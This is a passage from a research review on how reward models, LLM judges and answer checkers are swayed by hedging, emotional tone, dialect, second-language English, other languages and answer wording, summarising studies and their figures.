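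A preference for confidence could still be sensible if it reflected what the reward model itself knew. To check this, Fein and colleagues first recorded whether each reward model gave the right answer the highest score. They then attached a label of low, medium or high confidence to the right answer and recorded which label scored best. A reward model that used the labels well would favour high confidence mainly on questions that it got right. The rank correlation between the two results was 0.35 for the Skywork V2 model based on Llama, between 0.07 and 0.27 for three others, and about zero for DeBERTa. So the preference reflects some knowledge, but not much. (Removing one direction from the models' internal representations reduced the penalty for hedging in all five.)

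### Is a hedge style or content?

In the 2024 benchmark, a hedge should have no effect on the score, whereas Fein and colleagues allow it an effect that depends on whether the answer is right. Both standards are reasonable for their tasks. A judge that only checks whether "1953" matches the reference can ignore the words around the date. A reward model has to decide which answer is better to give someone, and if the date is wrong, a warning that it is doubtful helps the reader.

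For that second purpose, a hedge about a fact is part of the answer's content, because it is a claim about how reliable the answer is and can be more or less accurate. A single outcome is a poor test of that claim. A doctor who calls an uncertain diagnosis uncertain, and turns out to be right, has not given a worse answer than a colleague who confidently guessed the same diagnosis, but the ideal order ranks the confident guess higher. That order rewards accurate confidence only on average, over many answers.

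Other hedges are mostly courtesy. Someone who is quite certain can still say "I think you may have dropped a minus sign" to soften the correction. Academic writers often use "appears" in a similar way. Macharla Vasu and colleagues, for example, made a paper sound less confident by changing "difficult" to "appears challenging", which hardly changes the claim. In Biber's counts, hedges also tend to occur alongside contractions and "you", so a grader that penalises every hedge would also penalise conversational answers, even when they are no less certain.

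The subject of the question also matters. On Ghate and colleagues' questions about values, GPT-4.1-Mini showed the clearest preference for confident wording, and the effect was less uniform than on factual questions. This may be because many of the questions about values have no agreed answer, so a grader has less reason to treat caution as a sign of error. However, most of the graders were also different.

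### Emotional tone in older and newer judges

Typed decision models, which appeared in 2026, return a probability for each permitted answer without writing any text. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) compares eight of them with two LLM judges from 2024 and five from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Its twelve tests are based on CALM, an earlier benchmark of judge biases. One test concerns emotional tone, and the others cover features such as answer order, padding and invented citations.

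The tone test has 150 mathematics and science questions, each with two answers that reach the correct result. GPT-4-Turbo wrote one answer to be clear and the other to be less clear and coherent, then rewrote each in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone. The judges compared each rewritten answer with the original version of the other answer.

The table compares the generations by the share of verdicts that changed. Lukassen and colleagues first subtracted the changes that occurred when a judge saw the original prompt again.

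| Verdicts changed beyond chance, per 100 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Five LLM judges of 2026 | Eight typed models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional tone | 17 | 30 | 29–38 | 24–39 |
| Answers swapped | 37 | 21 | 1–6 | 8–24 |
| Worse answer padded | 16 | 2 | 0–3 | 0–10 |
| Better answer padded | 7 | 4 | 10–19 | 2–14 |
| Average of all twelve tests | 14.0 | 8.7 | 8.6–11.3 | 7.8–13.4 |

The median average was 9.7 for the 2026 judges and 11.5 for the typed models. One of the twelve tests works in reverse, counting verdicts that wrongly stay the same after the better answer's reasoning is broken. By this average, the 2026 judges are better than GPT-3.5 Turbo but slightly worse than GPT-4o. The 2026 judges have nearly stopped reacting to the order of the answers, which was a serious fault in both older judges. They react to tone at least as much as GPT-4o did, and about twice as much as GPT-3.5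 Turbo. They also penalise padding more. Because the tests measure such different things, their average is a poor guide to how a judge will handle register.

Changing the tone of the worse answer hardly mattered, because the judges already rejected it. Changing the tone of the better answer changed most verdicts, and the 2026 judges' median accuracy fell from 97 to 30 percent. In most of the tests, typed models rarely changed a verdict they had given with more than 90 percent probability, but an emotional tone reversed even confident verdicts.

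Bias does not explain all of this. "Accuracy" here means choosing the answer that GPT-4-Turbo had written to be clearer, and an emotional rewrite can make that answer less clear. One angry version begins "Seriously? Do I have to spell it out for you?", which most people would not want from a tutor. The judges were told to choose the more helpful answer and to ignore order, length and the assistants' names. Their instructions did not mention tone, and it's fair to count an insult against helpfulness.

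Whether an LLM judge changed its verdict depended far more on the rewrite than on the judge. Differences between prompts accounted for 90 percent of the variation, so some rewrites changed nearly every judge's verdict and others almost none. Lukassen and colleagues point out that these rewrites may have changed more than the tone.

The answers within the original pairs also differ in register. GPT-4-Turbo made some of the worse answers slangy (one ends "the pen's a dollar, dude") and others pompous (one calls a longer walk "an elongated duration of ambulation"). The 2026 judges chose the clearer answer in at least 94 percent of the original pairs used for the tone test. They may have preferred plain, neutral prose, but the worse answers were also deliberately less coherent.

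The cheerful rewrites are probably the fairest test, since cheerfulness is common in chatbots and rarely offends anyone. Making the better answer cheerful changed 44 percent of the median 2026 judge's verdicts, compared with 75 to 80 percent for the other tones. Lukassen and colleagues did not collect human verdicts on these pairs, so we don't know how often people would change their verdicts too.

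## Dialect and second-language English

Dialect offers a cleaner test of graders than tone does. Rewriting an answer in a cheerful or angry tone can change how useful it is, but changing its dialect need not change its claims. Researchers can also use parallel corpora, which are collections of texts written in two varieties with the same meaning.

Most of this research concerns African American Language, a variety of English that many Black people in the United States and Canada speak. Some papers call it African American Vernacular English. Its grammar differs from standard English in regular ways. For example, speakers can leave out "is", as in "What my partner iPhone PIN?" Studies usually compare it with white mainstream English, also known as Standard American English.

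Some parallel texts come from programs that apply such rules to mainstream English, and others come from people. Several studies use the same set of 2,019 tweets in African American Language, each paired with a mainstream version written by a crowd worker.

Elle (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, used an embedding model to check how close such pairs are in meaning. The tweet pairs had an average similarity of 0.92 and the rule-made pairs more than 0.98, while unrelated texts scored 0.41. This rules out large mismatches but not small losses of meaning, because replacing 5 percent of a tweet's characters at random still gave a similarity of 0.956, higher than the human rewrites.

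### When the answer is in African American Language

Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models on 1,843 RewardBench prompts, leaving out the programming items. One set of rules changed the grammar to that of African American Language, and a second changed the spelling to reflect pronunciation. Speakers of the dialect had checked both sets of rules in earlier work. They rated the respelled texts 4.69 out of 5 for keeping the meaning but only 3.01 for sounding natural.

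Mire and colleagues first translated the prompt and both answers from mainstream English into African American Language, and measured how often 17 reward models ranked the better answer first. Accuracy fell for all 17, by 4 percentage points on average and 7 at most, and the drop was statistically significant for 12. In one case, the prompt was a request for a partner's iPhone PIN. The reward model scored a refusal above the answer "1234" in mainstream English, but scored "1234" higher in African American Language.

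Dialect seems to disturb the rankings no more than other changes of wording do. InternLM2-20B lost 4 points in this test, but that may have little to do with dialect, since it lost 8 when Wu and colleagues paraphrased RewardBench in ordinary English. The Skywork 8B model lost 3 to 5 points when 30 percent of the words had typos. The comparison is rough because the tests used different subsets of the benchmark.

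The scores themselves show a much stronger pattern, with all 17 reward models scoring the mainstream versions higher (standardised effects between 0.44 and 1.03). But this pattern disappeared when Mire and colleagues scored 2,365 human-written pairs, most of them the tweets described above. Six models scored the mainstream version higher, nine the African American Language version, and two showed no significant difference. The effects ranged from 0.34 in favour of mainstream English to 0.65 in favour of African American Language.

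Mire and colleagues point out that reward models don't normally score tweets, and that these tweets had no prompt. The direction of the rewriting may matter too. The African American Language version is the rewrite in the RewardBench pairs but the original in the tweet pairs. A reward model that simply scored originals above rewrites would therefore favour mainstream English in the first set and African American Language in the second. Rewriting twice, as Reber and colleagues recommend, would help to separate the effect of dialect from the effect of rewriting, but neither set does this. Some of the penalty on RewardBench is probably for awkward text, given the low rating for naturalness. A better test would use answers that speakers of the variety wrote themselves in response to real prompts.

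The third experiment is the most informative about answers because it keeps the prompt fixed and changes only the reply. Mire and colleagues call it a test of mirroring, meaning whether a reward model favours a reply in the prompt's dialect. Every model preferred the mainstream English reply, whether the prompt was in mainstream English (average effect 0.62) or African American Language (0.57). Matching the user's dialect therefore gained a reply almost nothing. The replies came from the same translation rules, so the same doubt about their naturalness applies here.

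### When only the question is in African American Language

Elle tested ten reward models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, none of which Mire and colleagues had used. The material was ReDial, a set of about 1,200 reasoning problems that exist in both varieties. Each problem has one reference answer, and the score gap was

Δr = r(x_SAE, y) − r(x_AAVE, y)

where x_SAE is the problem in Standard American English, x_AAVE the same problem in African American Language, and y the reference answer. A positive gap means that the answer scored higher after the mainstream question.

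Eight of the ten models had a significant average gap. Five scored the answer higher after the mainstream question, and three scored it higher after the dialect question. The average gaps ranged from +0.48 for one Skywork model to −0.22 for another. The direction of the gap also changed with the type of problem.

| Type of problem | Average gap over ten models |
|---|---|
| Algorithms | +0.43 |
| Mathematics | +0.04 (not significant) |
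| Logic | −0.08 |
| Planning | −0.14 |

The standardised effects were small, at most 0.25. The raw averages also give more weight to models with wide score ranges, such as Skywork's. Even two closely related models could have gaps with opposite signs. A reward model from the Allen Institute for AI had a gap of +0.41 when built on the base version of Llama 8B and −0.19 when built on the instruction-tuned version.

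The answer y is the same on both sides of the formula and is never in African American Language, so this experiment can't show whether reward models penalise answers in that dialect. It also doesn't show that worse answers are selected for users who write in the dialect. Reward models are trained on choices between answers to the same prompt, which doesn't fix the overall level of scores for each prompt. A reward model could therefore score every answer to the dialect version half a point lower, and best-of-n would still select the same answer for both versions of the prompt. The gap would matter if a developer discarded every answer below a fixed score.

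The two studies look contradictory, since one found the same preference in all 17 models and the other found preferences that changed with the task. A simple model of the score shows how both can be right:

r(x, y) = a(x) + q(x, y) − d·D(y)

Here a(x) is the general level of scores for a question, q(x, y) is the quality of the answer, d is a penalty for dialect, and D(y) is 1 if the answer is in African American Language and 0 if not. The mirroring test compares two answers to the same question, so a(x) cancels, and if the answers are equally good, only d remains. Elle compares the same answer after two versions of a question, so the penalty cancels and the difference in a(x) between the versions remains. Training did not constrain that difference, so a reward model could have a stable penalty for dialect in answers but respond erratically to dialect in questions.

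The model doesn't account for the possibility that a grader understands the dialect question less well and so misjudges the answer. There is some reason to expect this, since every language model that Elle tested solved fewer ReDial problems when they were written in African American Language. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5.5 fell from 91.1 to 88.0 percent. Testing whether reward models have the same difficulty would require having them score right and wrong answers to both versions of each problem.

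### Single words, tokens and gradients

In another experiment, Elle did vary the answer, but each answer was a single word or part of a word. The prompt asked for "the greatest thing ever", and the reward models scored replies that occur only in dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", and replies that occur only in mainstream texts, such as "Calculate" and "regardless". The dialect replies scored higher, with an average standardised effect of 0.27. The effect was about 0.4 for Singaporean and Chicano English and close to zero for Indian English.

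Elle concludes that the reward models respond to dialect in context, not to the individual words. The result at least makes it unlikely that the models penalize a fixed set of dialect words. But the dialect and mainstream words are not equivalent pairs. "Calculate" is a strange answer to that question in any dialect, and it is on the mainstream list because the mathematics problems use it. Some of the preference for "lil" may come from being compared with poor alternatives like this.

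Elle also looked for the source of the difficulty in the language models on which graders are built. Such models read text as tokens, and the programs that divide text into tokens learned to do so mostly from standard spelling. "Building" can be one token, while "buildin'" may take three. On average, the tweets needed 0.07 more tokens per word in African American Language. The obvious suspicion is that this fragmentation makes the text harder to read. Elle tested the idea by making nine models read both versions one character at a time. The gap in accuracy between the dialects widened in five models and narrowed in four, so the extra tokens do not explain it. (All nine had learned from ordinary tokens, so the test can't exclude an effect during training.)

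Another experiment compared the gradients of the texts. A gradient lists the adjustments that training on a text would make to a model's parameters, so texts that teach a model similar things should have similar gradients. The average similarity was 0.35 between versions of the same problem in the two dialects and 0.57 between unrelated problems in mainstream English, so changing the dialect altered the gradient more than changing the problem did.

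Two details make this result less dramatic than it sounds. First, the gradients seem to change with any unfamiliar spelling. Deleting 15 percent of the characters from a mainstream text gave a gradient similarity of 0.36, and writing it in alternating capitals gave 0.29. Second, the unrelated problems came from the same benchmark and shared its format, which would make them look more alike. The result still suggests that models learn less from mainstream text about how to handle the dialect than one would expect from the shared meaning.

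### Comparing dialects side by side

LLM judges often compare two answers side by side, which may strengthen their reaction to dialect. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three language models rate the 2,019 tweet pairs on 12 traits, including intelligence, politeness and articulation. When the models rated each tweet alone, they gave mainstream English higher marks for the positive traits, with effects of about 0.6 to 0.7 for articulation. Most gaps grew when the models rated both versions together, and the average effect for DeepSeek-V3 increased by about half.

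Reward models behaved differently on mostly the same tweets, with more models favouring African American Language than favouring mainstream English. This may be because asking how articulate a tweet is invites a judgement of its language, while a reward model gives a general score that could also reflect how lively or natural the tweet sounds. Kondapally and colleagues did not test answers to questions, so their finding does not measure how LLM judges grade answers, but it is a reason to test those judges in both formats.

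### Second-language English in school essays

Dialect speakers follow the rules of their own dialect, whereas people who write English as a second language may make errors. Counting those errors may be justified when a grader is marking the English, but it is less justified when the grader is marking the content.

*Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, which rewrote answers in slang, also rewrote them in phrasing meant to sound like a non-native speaker's, such as "2x is becoming 8" in a mathematics answer. Llama 3.3 70B deducted an average of 1.35 points out of 10 from essays with this phrasing, and Qwen 2.5 72B deducted 0.90. Both deductions were at least twice as large as those for spelling and grammar mistakes, although both models were told not to penalize either. The researchers invented the phrasing, and real learners may not write like this.

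Gayed (2026), in *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, used real essays from TOEFL, a widely used test of English for university admission. The collection has 12,100 essays, 1,100 from speakers of each of 11 first languages. The grader was Gemma 3 27B with extra training on 480 other essays and their human scores, and it marked in half points on a scale up to 5. The official human scores are public only as three bands (low, medium and high), so Gayed compared the grader's marks for essays within the same band.

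In every band, speakers of German, French, Italian and Spanish received higher marks than speakers of Japanese, Korean and Chinese. The difference was 0.21 points for low-band essays, 0.33 for medium ones and 0.30 for high ones. These gaps are smaller than one step on the grader's scale, but they were enough to move many essays into a different band. Among essays that human raters had placed in the high band, the grader put 14 percent of the German speakers' essays and 48 percent of the Japanese speakers' in a lower band. Among essays that human raters had placed in the low band, it put 52 percent of the European group's and 34 percent of the East Asian group's in a higher one.

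Korean and Spanish speakers had written almost equal numbers of the training essays (56 and 52), yet the grader marked Korean speakers down and Spanish speakers up, so the makeup of the training essays doesn't seem to explain the difference. Gayed also cites an earlier study in which a version of GPT-3.5 trained to mark essays was more lenient than human raters, most of all to German speakers.

These are different essays by different people, so the gaps could reflect real differences in quality. Each band is wide, so if the European essays in the medium band tended to be near its top and the East Asian ones near its bottom, a fair grader would mark them differently. Some difference within bands is likely, because the human raters placed 43 percent of the European essays in the high band and only 22 percent of the East Asian ones.

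Position within the band probably accounts for only part of the gap. If each group's human scores follow a bell curve that fits its share of essays in each band, the European essays in the medium band would average about 0.1 points more than the East Asian ones, but the grader scored them 0.33 points higher. This estimate is rough, because errors in the human ratings would raise the expected difference somewhat and the real scores may not follow a bell curve. Gayed notes that the raw human scores, or a second rating of some essays, would settle the question.

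Training graders on more answers from English learners may reduce such gaps. In *Artificial Intelligence Bias on English Language Learners in Automatic Scoring*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied automated graders for middle school science answers. They found no bias against English learners when the training set included about 1,000 or more answers from these students, but possible problems when it included only about 200.

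### Native-like English and confidence in research papers

Macharla Vasu and colleagues controlled the content by rewriting the same papers in two versions. One used a broader range of vocabulary and phrasing, meant to represent native English, and the other used a narrower range, meant to represent non-native English. The non-native version had to remain grammatical and fit for publication. For example, studying something "is no straightforward matter" in one version, while to study it "in a systematic way is difficult" in the other. A second pair of rewrites made each paper sound more confident or more cautious.

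Six LLM reviewers rated the 504 papers from 1 to 10, seeing one version at a time. The table shows how often each version received the higher rating. On the remaining papers, the versions tied.

| Reviewer | Native-like higher | Non-native-like higher | Confident higher | Cautious higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 17% | 14% | 20% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19% | 21% | 40% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 33% | 32% | 36% | 27% |
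| Gemma 3 27B | 24% | 19% | 52% | 9% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 19% | 17% | 36% | 10% |
| GLM 4.7 | 37% | 34% | 55% | 19% |

None of the six reviewers showed a significant preference between native-like and non-native-like English, but all six significantly preferred the confident version of a paper to the cautious one. With the acceptance threshold set at a rating of 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted 21 percent of the papers only in the confident version and 2.8 percent only in the cautious one.

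The reviewers might have shown no preference because they couldn't distinguish native-like from non-native-like English. To check this, Macharla Vasu and colleagues instructed three of them to place substantial weight on linguistic style. All three then favoured the native-like version, GPT-5.5 by nearly seven to one, so the reviewers could detect the difference. Without that instruction, the difference hardly affected their ratings, but their comments still praised the presentation of the native-like versions more often and criticised it less.

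On a subset of 126 papers, all six reviewers rated a confident paper in non-native-like English above a cautious one in native-like English more often than the reverse. The difference was significant for four of the six.

In hedging, the confident versions were much closer to the original papers than the cautious versions were. The originals had 1.5 hedges per thousand words, the confident versions had 0.8, and the cautious versions had 13.6, so the reviewers were comparing something close to normal academic prose with unusually hesitant prose. Further tests on three of the reviewers fit this reading. Adding hedges to the confident versions lowered the ratings from all three, but removing emphatic words such as "clearly" had a significant effect only on Claude's. The cautious versions also scored lowest on an automatic check of factual consistency, at 0.895 out of 1, though their score rose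 to 0.935 when the check ignored hedges and emphatic words. As with the hedged answer about blood pressure, the ratings may have dropped partly because the cautious versions no longer fully made the original claims.

Non-native phrasing lowered scores by more than a point in school essays but barely lowered them in research papers. The essays departed noticeably from standard English, while the papers did not. A paper also gives a reviewer much more than its English to assess. The graders of the papers were mostly newer, and the essay study tested only two models from 2024, so the age of the graders could explain much of the difference. The simplest explanation, though, is that graders mark down phrasing that looks like an error, and that a wide or narrow range of English has little effect on the score if the English is correct.

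### The same content in other languages

Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, found that graders tended to give higher scores to languages that were rarer in their training data, which suggests that they don't mark down everything unfamiliar. Four reward models and four LLM judges scored the same questions and answers in 23 languages, all professionally translated. Hindi, Hebrew and Arabic tended to score highest, and English, French and Italian lowest. The LLM judges' averages differed by about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5. Graders were less certain about text in the languages they scored higher, but uncertainty explained only part of the effect.

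The graders still picked the better of two answers more than 90 percent of the time in most languages, so the usual accuracy test would not have revealed the shift in scores between languages. The shift matters when one cutoff applies to every language. In that case, the share of answers that a reward model accepted differed by up to 43 percentage points between languages. One poor answer to a loaded question about free speech scored −4.51 in English, below the cutoff, and +3.57 in Ukrainian, above it.

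The question and the answer changed language together here, so the effect on reward models is partly the same kind of shift in level that Elle measured between dialects. In *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, Yin (2026) compared translations directly. Four LLM judges usually called an English answer and its Chinese translation a tie, and otherwise chose the Chinese one more often. Although the judges did not favor English answers, every judge was most accurate in English, and presenting whole comparisons in Chinese or in a mixture of the two languages changed 10.7 to 14.4 percent of the verdicts.

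## Graders that check against a reference answer or rubric

Register should have little effect on a grader that has a reference answer, but wording can still affect the verdict. In the 2024 test of epistemic markers, GPT-4o accepted far fewer correct answers when they expressed doubt, even though it had the reference answer. How much wording matters depends on how the grader compares the answer with the reference.

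### One answer in five wordings

Suppose a question asks how long a train journey takes if the train leaves at 2 pm and arrives at 5 pm, and the reference answer is "3 hours". The table shows how four kinds of grader might treat five correct answers.

| Answer | Exact string match | Rule-based checker | Model-based matcher | Rubric: "states the journey time clearly" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | accepts | accepts | accepts | accepts |
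| 3 hours. | rejects | depends on its rules | accepts | accepts |
| 180 minutes | rejects | rejects unless it converts units | accepts | accepts |
| Three hours, mate | rejects | probably rejects | accepts | may reject |
| As long as two 90-minute films | rejects | rejects | may reject | may reject |

Exact matching compares the answer with the reference character by character, so a difference of one full stop is enough to fail it. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) gives the example of a question whose reference answer is "Federal Bureau of Investigation". Exact matching would reject "the FBI" and "F.B.I.", although both are correct.

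Some graders count shared words instead. They compute F1, which combines the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference with the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. This is less strict, but it measures shared meaning poorly. Saparina and Lapata (2025) point out in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* that "The early Polish state" would score zero against "Poland", although the two mean the same thing in their example. In the train question, "180 minutes" would score zero and the wrong answer "not 3 hours" would score 0.8.

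A rule-based checker is a program that picks out the final answer, tidies it up and applies rules for equality, such as treating 1/2 and 0.5 as the same number. It can match different forms of an answer only if someone has written a rule for them. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the pair "3 hours" and "180 minutes" to show how such checkers struggle with units.

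A model-based matcher is an LLM judge that reads the reference and the answer and decides whether they mean the same thing. It should judge "Three hours, mate" correctly. The comparison with films requires extra arithmetic, which a weak judge may get wrong.

The rubric in the last column contains the word "clearly", so a grader may judge the wording. It could mark down the casual answer for its tone. It could also mark down the film answer, and would have better reason to, because a traveller would have to work out the time.

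### How often rule-based checkers reject correct answers

Developers use rule-based checkers in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts many problems and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. A correct answer that the checker rejects is a false negative, and a wrong answer that it accepts is a false positive.

Huang and colleagues tested three popular checkers on answers to four sets of mathematics problems. They compared the checkers' results with GPT-4o's verdicts, which had agreed closely with human verdicts on 1,000 examples. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of such errors, including one that compared a rule-based checker with an LLM on the 500 mathematics problems in MATH-500.

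| Grader | Material | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Reported in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checkers, average | Four mathematics collections | 14% | – | Huang and colleagues |
| Rule-based checkers, worst case | Hard mathematics (Skywork-OR1) | 22% | – | Huang and colleagues |
| Hugging Face's rule-based checker | General science | 53% | – | Huang and colleagues |
| Rule-based checker | MATH-500 | 10.4% | 0% | Gupta and Joshi |
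| LLM as matcher | MATH-500 | 16.2% | 33.6% | Gupta and Joshi |

In Huang and colleagues' mathematics test, more than 99 percent of the answers that the rule-based checkers accepted were correct. Nearly all of the checkers' errors were rejections of correct answers, and these were much more common in science, where answers vary more in form.

In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) found that 38.5 percent of 226,000 answers rejected by a rule-based checker were correct. This is consistent with the 14 percent above, which is a share of correct answers rather than of rejections. If a model gets 82 of 100 problems right and the checker rejects 14 percent of those answers, it makes about 11.5 mistaken rejections alongside 18 justified ones, so 39 percent of all rejections are mistakes. This share grows as the model improves, even if the checker's false-negative rate stays the same.

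Xu and colleagues found that the most common cause was ordinary language in the answer or the reference, followed by formatting and then notation. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) used a different method and reached a different conclusion. It rewrote about 5,000 reference answers in ways that provably keep their mathematical meaning, so every rejection was a mistake. Four checkers each accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 percent of the rewrites. Two of them were Math-Verify with different settings, and they disagreed on 49.9 percent of cases.

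With Math-Verify's default settings, whitespace and punctuation accounted for 93 percent of the mistaken rejections. The program could accept an expression but reject the same expression followed by a full stop. About half of the rewrites changed whitespace or punctuation, which explains part of that 93 percent, but the checker was also far more likely to reject these rewrites (37 percent, compared with about 3 percent of the others). Xin's main results also leave out changes such as added units or surrounding words, which helps explain why ordinary language matters more in *TinyV*. Real models don't produce these variants equally often, so we can't tell from the acceptance rates how many of their answers a checker would wrongly reject.

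One advantage of these checkers is that they usually check only the final answer, often in a marked box, so the register of the explanation before it doesn't affect the score. A chatty solution and a textbook one that both end in a boxed 12 get the same score. Wording matters only in the final answer, where a model may lose credit for writing "twelve apples" instead of "12".

### Language models as answer matchers

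A language model can recognise rewordings that no rule covers, but it also accepts some wrong answers. The LLM in the MATH-500 comparison accepted a third of them. Gupta and Joshi conclude that model-based checkers often, but not always, lean towards accepting answers. In one study, AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics, accepted only 2 percent of wrong answers but rejected 39.2 percent of correct ones.

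A matcher can mistakenly accept a response for its wording alone, even when the response contains no answer. Gupta and Joshi describe tests in which the response was a single symbol, such as a colon, or a stock phrase that might introduce reasoning. Llama-3-70B accepted such responses 80.6 percent of the time on average, and GPT-4o accepted them 14.6 percent of the time.

Smaller judges seem to have more trouble with unusual wording. Saparina and Lapata used Qwen3 4B to match answers and compared it with a 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. The two models' accuracy differed by only 1.4 percent on average, but the small model was usually stricter and tended to reject less obvious rewordings. Even a small average difference can mean many errors on those answers. If 5 in 100 answers had unusual wording and all the extra errors fell on them, the small judge would wrongly reject more than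 a quarter of them. But this comparison was a preliminary check to choose a judge, not a study of judge size.

Huang and colleagues' results suggest that size is not the main factor in how well a model recognises correct answers. They gave language models the hard cases, which were the answers that the Hugging Face checker had not accepted. In three model series, going from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters raised the share of accepted answers that were correct from about 67 percent to about 81 percent. The share of correct answers that the models recognised hardly changed in two of the series (54 to 51 percent, and 54 to 55) and rose from 49 to 59 percent in the third. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained specially for answer matching recognised 86 percent. For a developer who wants a matcher that tolerates rewording and is cheap to run, training a model for the task looks more useful than choosing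 a somewhat larger general model.

### Answer keys with missing synonyms

Even a grader that matches answers perfectly depends on its answer key. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (Lelièvre, Mackintosh and colleagues, 2026) tests what language models know about the grammar and spelling that young children learn in Kiswahili and English. Each short-answer question has a list of accepted answers. Three LLM judges vote on whether a response matches, and they are told to allow differences in capitals, hyphens and spacing but not synonyms or paraphrases.

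Strict matching of this kind keeps a judge's taste from affecting the score, but it requires the list to contain every acceptable wording. During development, many models answered some questions with the same valid synonym, and the judges had to mark it wrong because it wasn't on the list. A Kiswahili-speaking expert later edited 10 of 138 questions, mainly to add missing correct answers.

All three judges agreed on 97 percent of the Kiswahili responses. This suggests that the judges were reliable, but not that the key was complete, because all three would reject a correct synonym that was missing from the key. The gap became apparent only because many models gave the same answer. If a single model had used a regional or technical term that the key lacked, its answer would have looked like any other mistake.

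### Student solutions in a standard form

Graders can't award partial credit for a mathematics solution by checking only the final answer. For *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 224 high-school exam solutions to 14 problems, with marks from experts. LLM judges received the problem, a reference solution and a step-by-step marking scheme. Gemini 3 Pro's mark differed from the expert mark by at least two points on 28.7 percent of the students' solutions, but on only 12.8 percent of solutions to the same problems written by language models. When a second person marked 50 of the students' solutions, the two human marks never differed by that much.

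Students write less tidily than language models do, so presentation could explain the difference. To test this, Mao and colleagues took 72 student solutions that the judge had misgraded by at least two points and rewrote them in a standard format without changing their logic. The judge was still at least two points off on 64 of them (88.9 percent) and gave exactly the right mark to two.

This rules out untidy presentation as the main cause of these severe errors, because if it were, tidying the solutions would have fixed most of them. In a separate analysis of 64 severe errors, only 18 involved non-standard formatting or skipped steps. In 26, the judge mainly gave credit for reasoning that wasn't there, and in another 20 it was too lenient about gaps in the logic. Tidying a flawed proof is unlikely to make the judge stricter about these problems.

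The test doesn't rule out a smaller effect of style, because a mark that moved from four points off to two would still count as a failure. The sample also contained only solutions that the judge had misgraded, so it can't show whether rewriting would have changed correct marks. Even the improvement on eight solutions may not be due to the rewriting. If a judge's marks vary from run to run, solutions chosen because they were misgraded will tend to be graded more accurately the second time.

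### A legal exam with a reference and eight criteria

In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, three language models wrote a judgment for the qualifying exam of the Polish body that hears public procurement appeals. The official examiners and GPT-4o both marked the papers. GPT-4o used the correct legal analysis and eight criteria from the examiners' documents.

| Paper by | Substance, of 90: examiners | Substance, of 90: GPT-4o | Language and style, of 10: examiners | Language and style, of 10: GPT-4o |
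|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 30 | 80 | 7 | 8 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 23 | 82 | 7 | 8 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 5 | 77 | 3 | 8 |

GPT-4o's scores for style were close to the examiners' on two of the three papers, but its scores for substance were far too high on all three. For the use of legal provisions, the examiners gave every paper 0 out of 30, while GPT-4o gave every paper 28.

GPT-4o seems more likely to have been lenient about everything than to have been misled about the law by polished language, although the examiners themselves said that the papers looked convincing at first glance. It gave all three papers between 80 and 91 percent of the available marks in both categories. A judge that was lenient about everything would do the same, and its style marks would match the examiners' whenever the style was good. Leniency also better explains the marks for Bielik's paper, which got 3 points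 for style from the examiners and 8 from GPT-4o.

Three papers on one case, marked by one automated judge from 2024, can't separate the two explanations or establish an error rate for legal grading. They do show that a judge can give high marks to work that experts failed, even when it has a reference answer and separate criteria. To test the effect of style, researchers would have to give the judge the same legal reasoning in polished and in clumsy prose.

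### Do narrower criteria help?

Rubric graders often give a yes-or-no verdict on each criterion. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts this format with a single overall judgement. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) describes checklists as a way to turn broad criteria into simpler decisions. If a grader only has to check whether an answer mentions walking, for example, slang should affect its verdict less.

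Splitting a rubric doesn't reduce the effect of style automatically, though. Suppose a rubric has k criteria with equal weight, and casual wording makes the grader wrongly fail each one with probability e. Each failure costs 1/k of the marks, so the expected loss is

k × e × (1/k) = e

With e = 0.1, a casual answer loses 10 percent of its marks on average, whether the rubric has one criterion or twenty. If the errors are independent, adding criteria makes the loss vary less around that average. Splitting a criterion into narrower ones reduces the average loss only if it lowers e. That seems likely for criteria like "says that the benefit fades if exercise stops" and less likely for ones like "argues persuasively".

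Evidence on whether detailed criteria help is mixed. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, used six configurations of two fairly cheap models to grade answers to questions from Taiwanese national exams. For 12 questions, Lin first removed the detailed criteria and then the official answer as well. Reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects differences between answers rather than between judges, was 0.880 with the full rubric, 0.888 with only the official answer, and 0.628 with neither. Scores also rose by 7.4 percent of full marks when the judges had neither. Nearly all of the rubric's benefit therefore came from the official answer rather than the detailed criteria.

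Six judges could agree with one another and still all mark down slang, so reliability doesn't show that judges ignore style. The one result Lin reports on style is that judges didn't seem to reward length. One model's answers were 2.3 times as long as the other's, and their average scores were almost equal, at 0.868 and 0.875. But the answers also differed in content and no human marked them, so the judges may have rewarded length in longer answers that were otherwise worse.

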